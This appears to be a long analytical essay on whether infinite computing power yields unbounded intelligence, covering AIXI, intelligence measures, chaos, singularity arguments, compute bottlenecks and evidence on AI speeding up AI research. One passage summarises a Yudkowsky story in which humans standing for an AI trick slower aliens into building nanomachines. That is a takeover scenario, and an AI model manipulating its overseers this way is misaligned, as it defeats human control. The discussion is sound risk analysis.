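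A more general argument works for any machine whose programs are finite texts. We can list all its programs, shortest first, and define a problem with a yes-or-no answer for each whole number *n*. The right answer is "no" if program *n* outputs "yes" when given *n*, and "yes" in every other case. Each program *n* then fails to give the right answer for *n*, so no program on the machine solves the problem. This is true however fast the machine is, even if it can complete infinitely many steps. An infinitely long program could get around the argument by containing the whole table of answers, but somebody would first have to work them out.

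## Would unlimited thinking mean unlimited intelligence?

A faster mind completes more steps of thought in a given time, but its conclusions may be no better. Hutter separates speed from intelligence by imagining a virtual world of digital minds that receives more and more computing power. The effect on the inhabitants depends on where the extra power goes.

### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

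If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their virtual surroundings equally, nobody inside can notice without observing the physical world, because their thoughts and clocks run faster by the same factor. At 1,000 times the original speed, a second outside would seem to last about 17 minutes, but a chess player inside would still think for five of her own minutes and make the same mistakes. If speed went to infinity, as in Yudkowsky's series, the inhabitants could live through an endless future in four calendar years and have infinitely many thoughts, but those thoughts would not necessarily be any cleverer than before.

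People outside might not recognise an intelligence explosion either. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks just like random noise, so a very advanced virtual society might look like noise too.

If the minds speed up but their surroundings don't, each mind has more time to think between observations. A mind that runs 10,000 times as fast as a person has the equivalent of about a week to think while it waits a minute for a colleague's answer. Hutter expects this to improve decisions, but perhaps only up to a point, because there may be a limit to what anyone can do with limited information.

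Speeding up only a mind's surroundings has the same effect as slowing down the mind. A doctor who gets test results within a minute instead of a week makes better-informed decisions, though she has less time to think about each result. Even with instant access to all the information in the world, she could use only a small part of it.

The extra computing power could also run more minds at the same speed. No individual would become more intelligent, but the society might, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter is unsure how much adding minds would help, and sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and its quality.

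A program also needs a method that can use extra thinking time. Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, but in complicated settings, especially where a program has to learn, the answers usually stop improving before they reach the best possible one.

### Games with a best possible player

Noughts and crosses has only 255,168 possible games, and a player who has worked through them all never loses. A computer with infinite power could play no better.

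Chess also has a perfect strategy. A powerful enough computer could find it by working backwards from the end of every possible game, assuming that each side picks its best move. No existing computer could finish this calculation, so chess programs can keep improving for a long time, but perfect play is the limit. Two perfect players could differ only in how quickly they chose their moves. Hutter suggests that the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player.

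The real world is far richer than chess and may offer an endless supply of harder problems. Even if performance on every task has a limit, intelligence in general might not. Finding out requires a way to add up performance across tasks.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything from a board game to a simulated universe. Whatever acts in it is called the agent, which repeatedly chooses an action, observes the result and receives a reward. In one example, the agent is rewarded for correctly guessing how many heads two tossed coins will show. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, while one that guesses randomly is right a third of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes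 its guess.

The agent's score combines its results in all environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment. The sum covers every environment whose behaviour a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

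Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs ten.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the definition's use of Occam's razor.

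Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, would get a very low score because it could do nothing except play chess. A simple program that kept track of which actions had worked would do better. Speed doesn't affect the score, because the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits however long the agent thinks. Two minds that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one is a million times as fast.

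All scores on this measure lie between 0 and 1. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) explain that no agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because some environments give every agent the full reward and others give every agent nothing. The measure therefore has a ceiling, but partly because its definition caps the rewards. This ceiling does not show that intelligence itself is limited, just as marking an exam out of 100 does not show a limit to what students can learn.

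### AIXI, the ideal agent

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world it is in, and gives each one a weight proportional to

2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × (the probability that *μ* would have produced everything AIXI has observed so far)

AIXI then considers every possible plan, where a plan specifies what to do after any sequence of observations. The value of a plan is

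Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> (weight of *μ*) × (expected future reward from following the plan in *μ*)

AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens, and starts again with new weights.

*Quantum AIXI* (2025) sets out the full formula, in which AIXI alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over what it might observe next, until the end of its lifetime. With four possible actions and ten possible observations per turn, looking 20 turns ahead means considering about 10<sup>32</sup> sequences. AIXI has to do this for each of infinitely many environments.

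Finding the shortest program for every environment would require solving the halting problem, so only a suitable hypercomputer could run AIXI. On such a machine, unlimited thinking could lead to the highest possible intelligence, but its intelligence score would still be a finite number below 1.

Even AIXI would not always succeed. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". Players who answer "yes" get the note, and those who answer "no" lose it. By the 13th note, an intelligent player has learned to say "yes", but this time the man shoots players who do. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent earns a higher weighted average across environments.

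Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the endpoint of a scale of machine intelligence. Human-level AI comes first, followed by superintelligence, by which they mean roughly a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Real machines could come ever closer to AIXI without reaching it. Steady gains in intelligence by brute force would require very rapidly growing computing power.

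A more basic difference between AIXI and a digital mind is that AIXI cannot consider a world that contains itself, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. A digital mind runs on a computer that is part of the world, and it may need to reason about that computer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about.

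### Making a finite score infinite

Whether intelligence goes to infinity can depend on the scale. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence *I* rises steadily towards 1, the score for perfect play. If this takes a year, *I* equals the time in years. He then measures the same program by 1/(1 − *I*):

| Time (years) | Original score, *I* | New score, 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
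| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Both scores describe the same program playing the same moves. Between 0.99 and 0.999 years, the original score rises by less than 1%, while the new one rises tenfold. The new score has a mathematical singularity at one year, but the program has only gone from almost perfect to perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a tiny rise in *I* seems to be only a tiny gain in intelligence.

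Rescaling can also turn an unbounded score into a bounded one. If a score *x* grows without limit, *x*/(1 + *x*) still stays below 1. A claim of infinite intelligence is therefore hard to interpret until someone explains what a given increase in the score would let the mind do.

Differences in intelligence could have very large consequences even if the score is bounded. Hutter points out that a split second can decide a race, and the winner may take everything. Among minds close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which one survived. Nobody knows where humans would fall on the scale. Hutter doubts that we are near the top, though he cannot rule it out. If we are far below it, progress toward the top could look like an intelligence explosion to us, even with an upper limit.

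### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A world that takes 1,000 bits to describe in one language might take ten in a language designed to describe that world. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the language is determined by a reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs.

The choice of reference machine is often harmless. One machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that switching also changes the guarantees for prediction only by constants, though these may be large. Legg and Hutter accepted that switching could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

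Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of reference machine can ruin AIXI. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing", they design a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one particular world. This world behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. AIXI might start out 99.9% sure that it is in this world. Breaking the rule would then have an expected reward below 0.001, so AIXI obeys whenever the expected reward for obeying is higher than that. As long as it obeys, it never discovers whether breaking the rule would really end its rewards.

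More computing power would not help, because AIXI has already completed every relevant calculation, and its choice follows correctly from its starting assumptions. It lacks an observation that it will never make.

AIXI with the wrong reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum on another version of the measure. It might predict only a third of the bits in a string correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. On a suitably chosen version of the measure, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is subjective.

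Nobody has found an accepted definition of a sensible reference machine, so the problem can't yet be solved by requiring one. Banning machines that need long translators would not be enough, because the rigged machine in the example above can run the ordinary machine's programs with only ten extra bits. AIXI could instead explore more and test the threat, but an agent that tests every threat will eventually fall into a real trap.

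This is a strong objection to ranking agents by their scores, but it does not remove the ceiling, since every score stays below 1 whichever reference machine is used. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and they use the measure as a guide rather than taking it literally.

### What the data do not contain

If a record gives only the average of two numbers, say 10, no amount of computing can show whether they were 9 and 11 or 4 and 16. This is an example of the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most about a million possibilities, however cleverly someone analyzes them.

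Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Machines of Loving Grace* that particle physicists have invented many theories but lack the data to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that knowing the positions approximately is not good enough in a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially. In the simplest case,

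error after time *t* = starting error × e<sup>*λt*</sup>

where *λ* measures how quickly errors grow. Every tenfold improvement in the starting measurements makes the forecast useful for an extra (ln 10)/*λ*. Each further digit of accuracy is harder to measure, but it buys only the same extra time as the one before.

Weather forecasts are better than historical averages for about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) cites a 2019 estimate that a tenfold smaller starting error would extend this to about 15 days outside the tropics and polar regions. If every further digit also added five days, the results would be as follows:

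| Starting error, compared with today's | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| the same | 10 days |
| one tenth | 15 days |
| one hundredth | 20 days |
| one thousandth | 25 days |
| one millionth | 40 days |

To forecast the weather a year ahead, meteorologists would need starting measurements 10<sup>71</sup> times as accurate as today's, which quantum uncertainty rules out. The real gains would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because errors in small swirls of air grow much faster than errors in large weather systems.

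Better computing can still improve weather forecasts. *HealDA* (2026) separates error in the starting state from the extra error growth that an imperfect model causes. Unlimited computing power could improve the model, and it could also help forecasters estimate the starting state from the observations they already have. AI systems that make these estimates still have errors about twice as large as those in one of the standard reconstructions of past weather.

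The true limit may be well beyond ten days. The 2025 study used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of past forecasts, and the adjusted forecasts were useful for at least 33 days. Forecasters could not have done this at the time, because the method relies on knowing how the weather turned out. Part of the gain came from correcting one model's faults, since the adjusted conditions helped a different model less. The study gives no reason to think that computing alone could remove the limit.

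Chaotic systems are also predictable in some ways. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. Chaos might also make whole brain emulation much harder. If a neuron magnifies tiny disturbances, a simplified model of it may not be accurate enough.

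### How much can a mind work out without experiments?

Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how much a mind could infer from very little data. In one of his short stories, stars start to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, one bit per second. After about seven weeks, the flickers have formed a picture of some four million bits. The people in the story are much smarter than we are, and they have ten years to study each picture before the next one arrives. They work out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional world.

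The senders turn out to be rather dim aliens whose computer is running our universe as a simulation. Humanity works out their psychology, gets access to their internet and tricks one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. All this takes half a billion years for the humans but three days for the aliens, so the humans think roughly 60 billion times as fast as the aliens do.

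The humans stand for an AI system, and the aliens for us. Yudkowsky argues that data limits what one can learn, but that the limit may be far beyond anything people have achieved. He suggests that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

However, thinking of a theory is different from having evidence for it. Endless laws of motion would fit three frames of a falling apple. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's gravity changes by about three parts in ten million, so an ordinary webcam could not show that gravity weakens with distance, let alone that Einstein's theory is better than Newton's. A preference for simple theories would not help, because a constant downward pull is simpler than either theory and fits the frames just as well.

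Even the humans in the story need new data, and they spend most of the half billion years waiting. They have to change their theory substantially after seeing the third picture, and they later learn a great deal from reading about the aliens' experiments.

Amodei gives this kind of waiting more weight. He imagines AI systems that work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Cells and animals would still grow at their usual speed, though, and many experiments cannot start until earlier ones finish. If a project takes one year of thinking and four years of experiments, infinitely fast thinking would shorten it from five years to four.

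Amodei also believes that a shortage of thinking often holds science back. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast. Over time, an intelligent system might also get around some of the delays, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals.

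With unlimited computing power, researchers could replace far more experiments with simulations. But to simulate a particular cell, they would first need the right physical laws and a good description of the cell, both of which depend on measurements.

Yudkowsky may well be right that people waste most of the information they receive. A mind that wasted none of it would learn much more from each experiment, but it would finish thinking sooner and have to wait for the next result.

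### Would it still be reasoning?

Suppose a mind could complete every possible inference at once. Philosophers have discussed similar minds since 1962, when Jaakko Hintikka proposed a formal theory of knowledge. In this theory, a person knows something if it is true in every situation that her information leaves open. The logical consequences of what she knows are also true in all those situations, so she knows them too. For example, anyone who knew the rules of chess would already know whether White can force a win.

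This property is called logical omniscience, and philosophers usually see it as a fault in the theory because no real person has it. The statistician Leonard Savage found the same difficulty in theories of rational betting. To satisfy the theory perfectly, someone betting on a distant digit of π would have to calculate that digit first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

A mind with infinite computing power might fit Hintikka's description. In 1991 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker pointed out that such a mind would have no use for deductive reasoning. People use deduction to find out what follows from their beliefs, but this mind would already know what follows from its own.

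If thinking means working things out, a mind with infinite computing power would do hardly any. It would draw every conclusion from an observation immediately, then have nothing more to work out until the next one. It would never look for a proof, check a doubtful step or be surprised by a result. It could still give a good reason for each of its beliefs, because reasoning arguably does not have to take time. The lines of a printed proof are all on the page at once, yet the later ones depend on the earlier ones, and the mind's beliefs could be connected in the same way.

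A mind that could think without limit would still not know everything. It could not know next year's weather in advance. Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a computer, and is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Knowing everything that follows from the axioms would not settle those statements.

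A digital mind could not be logically omniscient, because it could then solve the halting problem. If it could think for any length of time but never complete an infinite computation, it would always have more to work out. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a way for such a mind to assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet settled. Genewein and colleagues list it among the alternatives to AIXI. The mind might give a distant digit of π a one-in-ten chance of being 7 until it had time to calculate it, and its estimates would improve as it went on computing.

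## Do singularity arguments need infinite computing power?

As far as anyone knows, physics rules out infinite computing power. A singularity argument can still hold if its conclusion requires only a finite amount. Chalmers's version is a good one to check because he states each premise separately.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

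1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers also allows for "defeaters", such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the machines.

One of his reasons for the first premise is whole brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. Even the highest estimate of the computing power this takes, 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s, is finite.

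The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can keep improving, such as training a program, a better version should soon produce AI+. Emulating a brain might not be enough on its own, because a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. This premise also needs only a finite improvement, one step beyond the human level.

The explosion comes in the third premise. An AI+ is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than they can, and that machine can design a better one still. Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose intelligence can be measured on a suitable scale and each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, the machines would be over 100 times as intelligent as the first. If that is enough for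 AI++, the assumption of proportionality could fail at the 50th generation without affecting the conclusion.

Chalmers's argument requires each machine to improve on the last by enough for the gains to add up, since gains that shrink too quickly might not amount to much. The gains don't have to continue forever, which would make intelligence unbounded. Nor does the argument require an actual infinity, which would also take infinitely many generations in a finite time.

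### Three stronger claims

People sometimes expect a singularity not only to produce AI++ but also to solve every problem, end the scarcity of computation, or make all prediction impossible after a certain date. Each of these claims has a modest version and an extreme one.

| Claim | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Computers eventually find every answer that a program can find | Unbounded computation and memory |
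| Computers solve every problem by a certain date | More than an actual infinity of steps |
| Computation is plentiful for a fixed set of uses | Effectively unlimited computing power |
| Computation is plentiful for every possible use | Actually infinite computing power |
| People can no longer foresee most developments | Fast but finite change |
| Nothing at all is predictable after a certain date | No amount of computing power would do it |

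A computer with unbounded time and memory would eventually finish any computation that has an end, even one of 10<sup>301</sup> steps. Finishing all such computations by a given date would take infinitely many steps. Even a hypercomputer would have a halting problem of its own that it could not solve, and it could not supply missing measurements. But people who hope that AI will solve every problem may only mean problems such as cancer and poverty. Those presumably need a finite amount of computing, and much of the remaining work is not computing.

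A resource is scarce if people would use more of it than is available if it were free. Air in a park is finite but not scarce, because nobody can breathe enough of it to leave others short. Computation could become plentiful in the same way if demand stayed fixed. But digital minds can copy themselves, and every running copy needs computing power. If a single mind and all its copies doubled in number every day, there would be about 10<sup>31</sup> of them after 103 days, roughly as many as the Sun's entire output could power under favourable assumptions. Even if supply kept growing, it would be finite on any given day, so computation could still be scarce.

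Prediction can fail without anything becoming infinite, as in Vinge's account. Weather forecasts become useless after a couple of weeks, although nothing in the atmosphere goes to infinity. Fast technological change could make most forecasts about society useless too, though they would probably get worse gradually. A hyperbolic model gives an exact date, but that is when its equation stops having a value, not necessarily when anything happens in the world. Some predictions would still hold after any explosion. For example, energy would be conserved, and a signal from the Sun would take at least eight minutes to reach the Earth.

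### When a large number can count as infinite

Scientists often treat large quantities as infinite, with good reason. Water in a kettle appears to change abruptly from liquid to vapour at its boiling point. In the standard theory, a finite number of molecules produces a very steep change, which becomes a true jump only as that number goes to infinity. A litre of water has about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> molecules, so the difference is far too small to measure, and physicists use the infinite result.

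The philosopher John Norton distinguishes approximations from idealisations. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system, such as describing the kettle's steep change as a jump. An idealisation is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the real one. An infinite kettle is an example.

Norton points out that the approximation can work even if the idealisation does not. As the amount of water grows, its boiling behaviour approaches a limit, and that limit describes the kettle well. The approximation doesn't require an infinite body of water to exist, or even to make sense. Systems with infinitely many parts can behave strangely, and some violate the conservation of energy.

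The same distinction applies to Yudkowsky's series, whose smooth curve levels off if speed has a maximum. The table shows what happens as that maximum rises.

| Maximum speed, relative to the start | Time to reach 100 times the original speed (years) | Speed after exactly four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.98 | 185 |
| 1 million | 3.96 | 87,000 |
| 1 billion | 3.96 | 56 million |
| none | 3.96 | no finite value |

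The time needed to reach a hundredfold speed-up settles at 3.96 years as the ceiling rises, so forecasters can calculate it without knowing the ceiling. But the speed after four years depends almost entirely on the ceiling, which the infinite model leaves out. That model can therefore be a good approximation for the early part of the curve, even though no computer matches its end point.

The model's curve is a good approximation only if the real feedback is as strong as the model assumes. If that assumption is wrong, the early part of the curve is wrong too.

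### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, which would be a finite increase. Three of his objections concern the strength of the feedback from self-improvement.

Good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity growth lagged.

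The figure for chips weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to. If chip density doubled every two years from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, it doubled about 21 times, and each doubling needed only about 15% more research than the last. In Yudkowsky's series, the researchers also become twice as fast with each doubling, which more than makes up for the extra work. The series would reach infinity after about 4.7 years instead of four.

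This calculation assumes that nothing else slows the researchers down. Thorstad's second objection is that something will, because one slow part can limit the speed of a whole process, as in Amdahl's law. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) describes an economic model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which growth accelerates rapidly only if invention is fully automated. If people still have to do a sufficiently important part of the work, growth is steady.

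One reply is that AI may eventually take over the remaining parts. Another is that an explosion can still happen despite a bottleneck, as in the earlier example where no generation of computers could take less than a month to develop.

Software research also has bottlenecks. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss breakthroughs, such as the transformer, that are only useful in large systems. Automated researchers with small budgets for experiments might therefore struggle to find the next such breakthrough. They also discuss shortages of training data, which Davidson does not expect to stop an intelligence explosion.

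Thorstad's third objection is that exponential growth in computing power often brings only linear gains in performance, as it has in chess and weather forecasting. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests into one score, shows a similar pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope equivalent to about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, so each further 15 points would require ten times as much computation as the last.

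But gains that are linear on one scale can be exponential on another. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that each five-point gain roughly doubles the length of the coding tasks a system can do, measured by how long they take people. A gain of fifteen points would then mean tasks eight times as long. There may also be a lot of room for linear gains. If effective compute can grow by 32 orders of magnitude, the same slope would add about 480 points, which is 30 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody knows whether the slope would stay the same for that long.

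Thorstad's objections could defeat arguments for finite explosions as well as infinite ones. Suppose each doubling of computing speed needed three times as much work as the last. Even if researchers became twice as fast each time, the first ten doublings would take about 227 years and make computers only about 1,000 times as fast. Physical limits would not have caused the delay. Showing that infinite computing power is impossible therefore doesn't settle whether there will be an intelligence explosion. That depends on how strong the feedback is, which is partly a matter of measurement.

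### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

AI research needs people or machines to do the thinking, and computing power to test their ideas. If AI systems supplied almost unlimited research labour, progress would depend on whether that labour could make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out from the spending of AI companies. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

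d*A*/d*t* = *θA*<sup>*φ*</sup>*F*(*K*, *L*)<sup>*λ*</sup>

- *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and *θ* is a constant.
- *φ* measures whether improvements get easier or harder to find as the algorithms get better.
- *K* is the computing power available for research, and *L* is research labour, human or artificial.
- *F* combines the two into an amount of research effort.
- *λ* is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working side by side get in one another's way.

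The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. They are substitutes, like buses and trams, if *σ* is above 1, and complements, like left and right shoes, if it is below 1.

Suppose that research labour and computing power have equal weight, and that labour grows a million-fold while computing power stays the same. If *σ* is 2, research effort rises about 250,000-fold. If *σ* is 0.5, research effort only doubles, and even infinitely many researchers could not raise it further.

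Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. If the inputs are substitutes, the model produces an explosion when *φ* + *λ* exceeds 1. If they are complements, *φ* alone must exceed 1, in which case even a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. Both conditions are forms of the *p* > 1 condition for reaching infinity.

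To estimate *σ*, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing power per researcher, computing power and researchers are probably substitutes.

The first version of the model estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between computing power and labour, which makes them strong substitutes. Experiments need more computing power as leading models get larger, so the second version replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of the leading models. Its estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect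 complements.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. They had better data for the first version, but the second accounts for an effect that the first leaves out. Both rely on a weak assumption about research compute, which companies rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, neither estimate of *σ* would change, but if it varied over the years, both could be wrong.

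### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Their test is for something weaker, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In this case, AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. It happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

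- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have recently tripled each year, by the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, so the ratio is 1.
- **The effect of better AI on research effort.** Almost nobody has measured this.
- **The effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities.** On the ECI, this is about 6.5.

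The product is greater than 1 only if the second number is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the ECI has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

The best estimate so far is lower. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the ECI scores of its models had risen by about 16 points, which works out to growth of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true figure may be lower still. They also think the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

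The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. If research effort still only triples a year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. That is below the 9% estimate, so the same data can put the loop on either side of the threshold.

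Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay there, because AI might improve only some of the algorithms a system depends on. If two necessary processes each use half of a system's computation and AI makes one of them infinitely efficient, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates until the part AI cannot improve limits it. They also warn that AI progress might speed up in areas where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, but be slower elsewhere.

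### Explosions below a ceiling

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the same loop in the way that epidemiologists model a disease. In an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many people each patient infects. Burtsev's version is

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share that reaches the next system) / rate at which progress gets harder

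An improvement may not carry over to the next system if, for example, people take too long to check it. If the reproduction number is 0.5, each improvement leads to half as much further improvement in the next round, a quarter as much in the round after that, and so on. The total is twice the original improvement, which is useful but not explosive. If the number is greater than 1, each round adds more than the last.

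A reproduction number greater than 1 does not imply growth without limit. An epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect, and in Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can do. The reproduction number eventually falls below 1 again, though a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another round of growth.

Faster research does not remove the delay between rounds. Even if research were infinitely fast, an improvement could only be multiplied by the reproduction number once per development cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, it would double every six months.

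Burtsev ran the model with different strengths of feedback but the same ceiling. He placed human-level AI halfway between today's systems and the ceiling, and superintelligence 80% of the way up. The first column gives the highest reproduction number in each run, which follows from his formula.

| Highest reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
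| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the last row, superintelligence follows human-level AI within six months, although the ceiling is finite and no higher than in the other rows. Burtsev took the 24 years from a survey of experts and chose most of the other numbers to show how the model behaves, so these results are not forecasts.

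The loop may also run through several companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither would pass the threshold alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying performance data on released and unreleased models, along with training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and also interviewed about 15 employees.

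METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, measured on the company's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the tests, and is only 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

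METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. If that is right and the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. People still ran the research, mostly using AI as an assistant.

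Outsiders can't easily check the 80% figure. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. Employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In an earlier METR survey of technical workers (2026), METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew that people tend to overestimate their gains.

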